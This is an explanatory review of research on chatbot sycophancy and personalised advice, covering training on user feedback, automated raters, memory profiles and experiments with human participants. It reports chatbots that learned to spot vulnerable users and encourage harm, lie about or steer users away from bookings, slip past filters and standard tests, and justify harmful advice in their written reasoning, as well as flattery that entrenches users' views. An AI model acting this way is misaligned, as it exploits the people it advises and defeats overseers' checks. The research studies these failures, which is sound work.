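Training favours this behaviour because it wins more approval than treating every user the same way. Suppose 100 users describe an urge to take drugs, and 98 would approve only of discouragement while the other two would approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that discourages everyone pleases 98 users, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100.

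Training on pooled feedback can therefore produce a kind of personalisation without a separate reward model for each user. The chatbot learns one general rule for responding differently to different people. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see very little wrong, because the harm falls on a few people who can be identified as vulnerable from the text.

#### Safeguards that failed

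Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, the chatbot also trained on the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and politics, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour even though the filter had left only borderline conversations. In booking, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it learned to steer users away from the trip, which is harder to detect.

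Standard tests missed most of this. The team gave the trained chatbots two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language, and scores often didn't change. When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original, probably because nothing in the tests suggested that the user was one of the 2%. Safety examples made the problem harder to find because they improved test scores without making therapy conversations much safer.

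The developer could look for harm in conversations like those used in training. A language model used this way detected the open encouragement in therapy and politics but often missed the subtler behaviour in booking and decisions. Outside testers would find this even harder because they don't usually have the training conversations.

The team also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified encouraging harm as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, so asking a chatbot to explain its advice is not a reliable check. Researchers don't know how closely this written reasoning matches the process that produces the answer.

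#### What simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would approve of harmful advice. Their experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users, if they exist and their messages distinguish them from other users. It doesn't show how many real people would approve of harmful advice. The team consider the feedback plausible for some minority of people, but describe the set-up for decisions as unrealistic. They didn't use real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to harmful advice.

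Real feedback is also much scarcer. In the live test at Meta described earlier, only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a vulnerable minority might leave too few ratings for training to pick out. Training in that test also aimed for helpfulness and safety, and the observed changes were milder.

The simulated users' tastes were also fixed before training, so the experiment can't show whether people come to want more encouragement. It also doesn't test the chatbot's incentive to change people for the sake of later rewards, because the main experiments rewarded it over only one or two exchanges. The team tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

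### Automated raters and their instructions

Many developers now use a language model as the rater, which is cheaper than paying human raters and seems to avoid their preference for flattery. But the model's instructions can accidentally lead it to reward flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 of the 3,602 values from a study of real chatbot conversations. The 20, which included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, seemed especially likely to make an automated rater favour flattery. The researchers asked the model Claude Opus to write a set of marking criteria, or *rubric*, for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding a contentious correction even when the user had the facts wrong. Each value also had a second rubric that favoured its opposite.

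They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with each rubric. For every question the model wrote several answers, the rater scored them, and training favoured the answers that beat the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily:

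| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The gap had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. But a model trained with a neutral rater agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasising the values raised the rate by only about two points over ordinary training. The growing gap also does not show that advice would keep getting worse indefinitely, because the rubrics never changed and the experiment stopped at 1,000 steps.

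The choice of values also matters, because when Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 20 random values instead, some increased agreement and others reduced it. They present the experiment as proof that a kind-sounding rubric can encourage flattery. They caution that they can't tell from one small model and a set of values picked for the purpose how often this happens in commercial training.

### When warmth brings errors with it

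Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot more cheerful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that changing a chatbot's manner can also change the content of its replies. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o.

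The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model.

The training process itself doesn't explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the cold models did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their ability in mathematics and on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so they hadn't become less capable in general. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar effect, but a weaker and less consistent one.

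The result may come partly from how the team defined warmth. Their warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate people may also validate their mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that a friendly tone alone would have this effect. All the tests had correct answers, so they also don't show how warmth affects advice on matters without a clear answer, such as a family quarrel. Still, the effect of sadness matters for advisers, because people often ask for personal advice when they are upset.

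### Giving the model a profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how profiles change advice. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic people, designing each message to get a chatbot to agree with a questionable claim. They then gave the messages to 14 models, preceded by different kinds of text.

A paragraph about the right person, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase averaged 6.97 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference, so the effect depends on whether the profile fits the message.

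Previous conversation had smaller effects. Long conversations about a person's life raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different person. A long series of questions about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Compared with no added text, a profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The increase was 2.42 points when the technical questions came between the profile and the message, and 3.53 when a long personal conversation did. A profile may influence the model less when it is further from the message, and a personal conversation may already contain much of the same information as the profile.

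Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their figures probably overstate the effect on real users. Synthetic people express their preferences more clearly and consistently than real ones, and the team wrote each message to suit its profile. Their main grader, a version of Gemini, scored its own answers as well as those of the other models.

#### Profiles of real students

Jain and colleagues used conversations from 38 students, who had sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each on subjects such as coursework, health and travel. The team then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the person had done something wrong.

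| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

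A memory profile here is a language model's summary of the student's conversations. For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise.

Facts in a profile can justify more agreement, as with the brother's gambling debts, but that explanation is unlikely here. The ten conflicts came from strangers on Reddit, so a student's questions about coursework or travel would rarely bear on who was at fault. Agreement also didn't depend on how accurately the model had judged the student's personality.

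The team separately asked students how closely each political explanation reflected their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no difference on average. But if the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were between a quarter and half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than if it had inferred nothing. A model may therefore be able to tell someone they did nothing wrong without understanding them, but need to understand them to adopt their perspective.

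The students talked only to GPT 4.1 Mini, and the team built the profiles themselves because they had no access to the memory systems in commercial chatbots. For Llama 4 Scout, they had to leave out 38% of the students' conversations because the model responded with nonsense, so its result is less reliable than the others.

#### More independent as an adviser, less so in a debate

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a more favourable result for personal advice. They gave nine models a random description of a user's age, background and personality. A language model then compared each personalised answer with one written without the description. A result of 50% would mean the description made no difference.

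For personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally supportive in about 66% of comparisons and more hesitant in 70%, but it more readily accepted the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The models often used a person's traits to question that person's description of the problem. For example, a chatbot that knows a woman tends to worry might ask whether her brother's silence really means that he is angry.

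For moral questions from Reddit, the descriptions again made answers more supportive and hesitant, but had no consistent effect on how the models assigned blame. In debates, the descriptions made the models more open to the user's opinion. When a user disagreed with an argument the model had just made, the personalised reply was more open in about 73% of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl propose that a model takes on a role suggested by the conversation and that personal details strengthen that role, so a model acting as an adviser uses them to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a social peer uses them to get along with the user. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the advice questions and the debates differed in much more than role, and the models weren't given the same question in both roles. The proposal also doesn't explain why the models became no more independent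 on moral questions, which Kelley and Riedl class as advice too.

In another of Kelley and Riedl's tests, a model had to defend a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against the user's wish for something more enjoyable, such as an extreme workout. The model increasingly gave in over ten rounds of objections. Having a description of the user made no difference, but the model gave in more often when the user argued from personal experience. Kelley and Riedl count this as a conversation between peers, though someone who wants help with a long-term goal seems to want an adviser.

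### Why the results on profiles differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the profile fitted the question. Kelley and Riedl assigned their descriptions at random, so the descriptions resembled the mismatched profiles that had little effect in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A random description gives the model personal details but few clues about what the user wants to hear. Fit can't be the whole explanation, though, because random descriptions did make the models more accommodating in debates.

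The wording of the questions also differed. Kelley and Riedl cut the background from their advice questions and kept only the central point, which left less of the user's opinion to agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages that invited agreement, and the conflicts in the experiment by Jain and colleagues ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A profile might help a chatbot question a neutral account of a problem and still make it more likely to endorse a firm opinion.

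The experiments also measured different things. An answer can question how the woman sees the quarrel without suggesting that she was unfair to her brother. Kelley and Riedl would record such an answer as more independent, while Jain and colleagues would record it as sycophantic.

The effect of a profile depends heavily on the model. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 hardly changed when given one, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a lot in at least one experiment. Personalisation therefore probably doesn't have to lead to flattery, and users can learn little about their own chatbot from an average across models. Researchers could test this better by giving the same models the same questions and separately varying the fit of the profile, the instruction to personalise and the role.

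### Deciding when to use a profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest *gating* profiles, or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. A chatbot can answer a question about vaccine safety without being told that the user distrusts doctors. To advise a user on a loan, though, it needs details of their savings and children, and the same question may also contain a false claim. The gate would have to detect such cases before the chatbot answers.

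A developer could instead keep the facts about the user's situation and remove her opinions and preferences, but Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that this may not be enough. In a test with one model, age, education and other basic details alone made its replies in debates more open to the user's opinion, while neutral text unrelated to the user had no such effect.

Jain and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could compare its personalised answer with one written without context, and offer another perspective if the personalised answer is much more agreeable. They also recommend showing users which memories affected an answer and letting them reduce personalisation. None of these experiments tested whether such measures work, and comparing two answers would require more computation for each reply.

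### The missing experiment with real users

None of these experiments tested the whole feedback loop with real users. Williams and colleagues retrained their chatbot repeatedly, but on simulated users with fixed tastes. Jain and colleagues followed real students, but didn't retrain a model on the students' approval or measure whether the students came to want more agreement. Jain's team expects models to mirror people more strongly after longer use, but this remains a guess.

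In a full test, people would use an adviser for months while researchers retrained it several times on their ratings. A comparison group would use an adviser that didn't learn from them. At each stage, researchers would give both advisers the same questions and ask both groups to rate a fixed set of answers, some franker and some more flattering. If the advice became more flattering while ratings of the fixed answers stayed the same, the adviser would only be learning what people already liked. If people also began to rate the flattering answers more highly than the comparison group did, that would be evidence that the adviser was changing what they wanted.

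## Experiments with people in a single conversation

Simulations rely on assumptions about how users react to flattery. Experiments with real people can measure that reaction, at least over a few minutes, but the results of two large projects seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery left people surer of themselves, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, found that a flattering chatbot brought opposing choices closer together.

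### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with human advisers. They used 3,027 general requests for advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. They also wrote 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible actions, such as deceiving someone. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

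The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit posts. The poster had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins, and asked if that was wrong. The most popular human answer explained that when a park has no bins, visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that it wasn't wrong, praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

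On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The best-known figure from this work is in the abstract of the version published in *Science* in March 2026, where Cheng and colleagues state that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This could mean that the models' rate was 1.49 times the human rate or 49 percentage points above it.

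The published figure of 49 is most likely a gap in percentage points, although it appears as a percentage in the abstract. The equivalent figure for general advice in the October 2025 preprint is 47, which the preprint's chart shows as the difference from a human rate of 39%. The models therefore endorsed the user's actions about 86% of the time, whereas a relative increase of 47% would give only about 57%. A relative increase would also make no sense for the Reddit posts, because the team chose them in a way that made the human rate zero.

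These rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user's actions. For general advice, a typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of 3,027 replies, so 86% is the share of clear verdicts that favoured the user. The human answers came from columnists and popular Reddit users, who may be blunter than a friend.

### Quarrels discussed with a supportive or a critical chatbot

The *Science* version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The preprint describes two experiments with 1,604 people and gives the size of the effects.

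In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a fairly minor conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team instructed the chatbot to be either sycophantic or critical, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

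Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table gives the average rating with the sycophantic chatbot minus the average with the critical one.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
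| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to return to it. The results hardly changed when the team took account of personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, including people who aren't especially vulnerable or naive about technology.

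The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, although these ratings are better evidence about real advice. People know more about their own lives than about a stranger's Reddit post, so a chatbot's opinion may influence them less. However, nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right afterwards may have been correct.

We also can't tell from the experiments how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The percentages in the table imply that people who discussed their own quarrel with the critical chatbot rated themselves about 4.2 out of 7 for being right, while those who used the sycophantic one gave about 5.2. Flattery made people surer if they would have given 4.2 without a chatbot, but if they would have given 5.2, flattery had no effect and the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves.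 To find out, the team would have needed a group that didn't use a chatbot.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a comparison. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks that seemed likely to produce the result they expected. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, investing money and choosing whether to cooperate with a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect how much real money someone received.

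Each participant made three or four decisions without a chatbot, three or four with an ordinary one, and three or four with a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic version had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus an instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards and their reasons for it. Both versions ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, chosen at random.

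#### One decision from start to finish

One of the tasks was a *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. The participant had $3 and could send any amount to a stranger. The researchers doubled whatever the participant sent, but there was a 10% chance that the stranger would get nothing. The task went as follows:

1. The participant read the rules and answered two questions to check that they had understood them.
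2. They chose the option closer to their *initial leaning*, the choice they favoured before taking advice. The options were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount".
3. The computer assigned them at random to no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic one.
4. If they had a chatbot, they began with a ready-made message that explained the decision and stated their leaning. They could edit it first, though few people did. The conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes.
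5. They moved a slider to send between $0 and $3. They then said how certain they were that this was the best choice for them and guessed what other people had done.
6. If they had talked to a chatbot, they rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they would like the same one again.

The researchers listed reasons to send money, including the doubling and the wish to be generous, and reasons to keep it, including the risk of losing it and the participant's own needs. A language model then read each conversation and recorded which of these reasons the chatbot had mentioned. An impartial chatbot would mention the risk of loss equally often to people who wanted to give the money and people who wanted to keep it.

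The ordinary chatbot also favoured the participant's side. Across the 30 tasks, it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version, which had instructions to build up the user's confidence.

#### How the choices changed

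Conlon and Schwardmann measured *polarisation* as the gap between people with opposite leanings:

polarisation = average choice of people who leaned up − average choice of people who leaned down

In the dictator game, leaning up means leaning towards sending more. To combine the tasks, the researchers expressed each choice in standard deviations, which measure how much people's choices in that task varied without a chatbot.

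Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103, which shrank the gap by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth. If the standard deviation in the dictator game were $1, people inclined to be generous would send about 11 cents less and everyone else about 10 cents more.

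The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Flattery therefore removed most of the *depolarisation*, the movement of people with opposite leanings towards each other, but it did not push their choices further apart than they were without a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the reduction was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The only task with a nearly significant increase was about how much people would pay for coffee. Each task had only about 170 people in each condition, so the result for any single task, including the dictator game, is much less certain than the overall average.

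Part of the effect may come from the way some tasks limited people's choices. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating or not, so a person who already planned to cooperate could change their mind but couldn't become more extreme. When the researchers used people's certainty about their choices instead of the choices themselves, the overall reduction fell from 0.22 to 0.14, which is still clearly more than zero.

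Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% also predicted that it would polarise people's choices. Only 10% predicted depolarisation at least as large as the experiment found.

### Why a flattering chatbot can bring people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot flattered people but also told them things they hadn't considered. Someone who wants to keep the $3 has probably already thought about their own needs, so hearing about them again changes little. But they may not have worked out that each dollar they send is worth $1.80 to the stranger on average, after allowing for the risk of loss. One new point against a person's leaning could therefore have more influence than several familiar points in its favour.

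Two conversations about a similar task illustrate this. Participants had $3 each and could pay into a group fund, which the researchers increased by a fifth and split equally among three people. One participant leaned towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot said that this was tempting but that everyone would end up with less if they all thought that way. It also correctly explained that the participant would get back only 40 cents of each dollar they contributed. This participant contributed $1.61. Another with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot said that their past experience of ungenerous people was a valuable guide. Two conversations can't prove what caused either choice, but the first shows how a chatbot can be agreeable and still offer the other side of the argument.

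The wider results support this explanation. In the seven tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also moved together less in tasks where the chatbot's points were more one-sided. The balance of its points predicted this better than its tone did, and flattering language was the weakest predictor.

Other explanations fit less well. If obvious flattery had made people suspicious, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more depolarisation, but it produced less. If the chatbot had confused people, their accuracy should not have improved. Extra time to think is harder to rule out, because people without a chatbot went straight to their final choice. Tasks in which people took longer didn't show more depolarisation, which counts against this explanation. A more direct test would have been to have some people spend three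 minutes thinking alone about the decision.

Depolarisation also isn't always an improvement. Two people who move closer together on a tax question may both be getting closer to the truth. In the dictator game, two people may have good reasons to choose differently, for example if one cares more about strangers and the other needs the money more. The gain in accuracy shows that the chatbot helped with factual questions, but for decisions that depend on values, we know only that people's choices became more alike.

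### Why both results can be true

The two projects compared flattery with different baselines. Suppose people rate how right they were in a quarrel from 1 to 7, and the averages are 5.0 with no adviser, 4.8 with a flattering chatbot and 3.8 with a critical one. The flattering chatbot leaves people slightly less sure they were right than they would be alone, because it mentions a few arguments for the other side, but one point surer than the critical chatbot does. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that flattery made people less sure or more sure, depending on the comparison.

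These numbers are invented, but they fit the projects' results. Both found that a more flattering chatbot leaves people closer to their original position than a less flattering one does. The projects differ on whether people would be better off with no chatbot, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested this.

The tasks also differed. In the dictator game, the chatbot can learn all the rules from the participant and work out the result of each choice. When the woman asks about her brother, the chatbot has only her side of the story, so it has less information to challenge her view with and its flattery may matter more. She also has more at stake emotionally than someone dividing $3 with a stranger.

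The evidence for depolarisation is weaker for the eight tasks, out of 30, that involved moral questions. In these tasks, the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. This result doesn't differ significantly from zero or from the result for the other tasks. The moral tasks were about money, public policy and strangers, not the participants' own relationships.

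Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann mostly recorded choices with real consequences. People may change their minds about apologising when they next see the other person, or plan to apologise and never get round to it. Actual choices are stronger evidence, but choices about a few dollars may be little help in predicting whether someone will call their brother.

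An experiment could settle much of this by asking people about a current quarrel and assigning them to an ordinary chatbot, a critical chatbot or no chatbot. A month later, the researchers could ask both sides of each quarrel whether anyone had apologised.

### Political attitudes and rule discovery

Politics is closer to people's identities than most of the 30 tasks. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to four highly polarised issues in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard chatbots had no effect on these attitudes, while chatbots designed to flatter or to challenge people sometimes changed them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, emphasise that sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. These accounts are compatible if the chatbots that made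 attitudes more extreme were the ones instructed to flatter. Ordinary chatbots would then be too balanced, or too weak an influence, to make people's politics more extreme in one conversation.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) found a less reassuring result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether they fit. The rule is that the numbers increase, but many people guess "even numbers that go up by two" and test only examples such as 8, 10, 12. These fit, so people grow more confident in their guess. They could discover their mistake only by trying a set that breaks their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

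Psychologists call this habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes *confirmation bias*. Conlon and Schwardmann describe Batista and Griffiths' result as evidence that using AI may worsen the bias in this puzzle. A chatbot that goes along with the user's mistaken guess could supply more correct examples that fit the guess without revealing the mistake. Such a chatbot resembles the truthful but selective one in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

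Wason's puzzle has a correct answer, as did the seven tasks in which an ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy, but in those tasks the chatbot could usually calculate the answer from the rules it received. In the puzzle the rule is hidden, so a helpful adviser has to suggest ways to prove the user wrong. Personal advice is often more like the puzzle. If the woman believes her brother is using her, she could ask the chatbot for more signs of it, or ask what he would have done differently if he weren't.

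### Approval levels off

When the alternative is a critical chatbot, the experiments support the first premise, that users approve more of advice that agrees with them, but not the stronger claim that more flattery always wins more approval.

Naveed and Fain tested this with four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate. A mildly sycophantic version was supportive and criticised only gently, while a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. In one experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They then rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

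Naveed and Fain also tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user repeatedly arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows the share of answers still correct at the end, along with people's ratings in the policy discussions.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
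| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 points | +0.64 points |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 points | +0.47 points |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 points | +0.52 points |

People felt less respected by the objective version than by any of the others, and were less satisfied with it. They also trusted it less than they trusted the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the ordinary version, because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. Both scored slightly lower than it on satisfaction.

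Naveed and Fain call the contrast between the objective version's accuracy and its ratings an "accuracy-approval gap". Accuracy and approval come from different tests, so the gap doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have had a colder tone, and the experiment can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. If tone was the problem, developers could make the advice more popular without making it less frank.

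In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, asked one of the four chatbots for feedback and then revised them. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between chatbots. For a simple task, frank feedback may have little practical advantage to offset its lower appeal.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar limit to the appeal of flattery. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations, the experiment would probably have detected any strong demand for extra flattery. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as a typical model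 on the market, so companies may already be close to the level most people like.

Participants also didn't seem to be looking mainly for reassurance. When they could say which tasks they wanted to discuss with a chatbot, they asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had correct answers, and less often with moral ones.

Together, these results suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to agreeable, then levels off. Training on approval would make a frank adviser more flattering, but on average it would do little to push flattery beyond the level of current chatbots. Flattery would then settle at that level, as it does when users have a fixed taste for agreement.

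These results warrant caution because averages can hide a minority who want much more agreement, and Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a chatbot to treat such people differently. Also, the extra flattery in these experiments came from written instructions, which may produce clumsy praise. A company that trained its chatbot on millions of ratings might find kinds of flattery that people like better.

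### Firmer views after one conversation

The evidence for the third premise, that agreeable advice makes people's views firmer, depends on how strong the flattery is and what it is compared with.

Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery leaves people more sure of themselves than criticism does. Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison with no chatbot, and asked how confident people were that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured. Compared with no chatbot, the more sycophantic chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings 0.12 standard deviations further apart in this confidence, but did not push their choices apart. The ordinary chatbot did not have this effect. Strong flattery can therefore entrench people's views without immediately changing what they do, and measuring only choices would not reveal this.

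People also became more certain that their exact choice was the best one for them. In tasks without a correct answer, this certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and 0.19 with the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the increase with the ordinary chatbot as a sign that people learned something useful. But the more sycophantic version gave fewer opposing points and made people even more certain, so at least some of the increase probably came from reassurance.

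Naveed and Fain found weaker effects on policy opinions. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions. This rate and the average rise in confidence differed little between the four chatbots. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. This suggests that a franker adviser can sometimes make people doubt themselves, but the result was no longer clearly significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With only about 50 people per chatbot, the experiment could also have missed modest differences.

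A single sitting provides much less evidence about whether people come to want more agreement. Cheng and colleagues asked people after one conversation whether they intended to return, so the answers may reflect an existing taste for agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven conversations in about an hour. The effect on their choices showed no clear trend from the first task to the last, but an hour is probably too short for a habit to form.

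Among participants who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between opposite leanings by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among those who used AI less often. If regular exposure to flattery made people easier to entrench, we would expect a smaller reduction among frequent users. But frequent users also found the chatbots more useful and enjoyable, and they may have been more open to advice before they ever used a chatbot.

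## Experiments with people over repeated use

An experiment with a single conversation can show that flattery has an effect, but not whether the effect grows. Suppose one flattering conversation leaves the woman who quarrelled with her brother one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that she was right. A week later, that extra certainty may have disappeared, stayed at one point despite further conversations with the chatbot, or grown a little with each one. Only the third outcome is drift, and researchers can't distinguish it from the other two by measuring her certainty only on the first day.

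Researchers have to measure the same people several times, in at least two groups, because people change over a long study for many reasons, including getting used to the study. If users of a flattering chatbot and users of a neutral one become more certain at the same rate, flattery isn't the cause. A steadily widening gap between the groups would be evidence of drift.

### Three weeks of flattering advice

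*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total, one of which lasted three weeks. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The team instructed the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, the team generated an ordinary reply and then had the model remove any validating language. The last two experiments included a challenging version that questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

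Three short experiments came first. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want from either a chatbot or someone close to them. They wanted much more understanding and recognition from people than from chatbots, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for understanding and recognition, but no higher for information. In the third, 592 people talked to a chatbot and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

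In the three-week experiment, Ibrahim's team randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three chatbot versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot each had 12 conversations, choosing from 16 topics the team built around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery could do harm.

Users of the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of users of the neutral version. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. The team's explanation is that users had begun to compare people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood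 by people than by the chatbot, but the difference was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version.

Most of these differences did not grow. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot increased over the three weeks, and it increased faster with the sycophantic version. People's certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly, and was no higher with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one.

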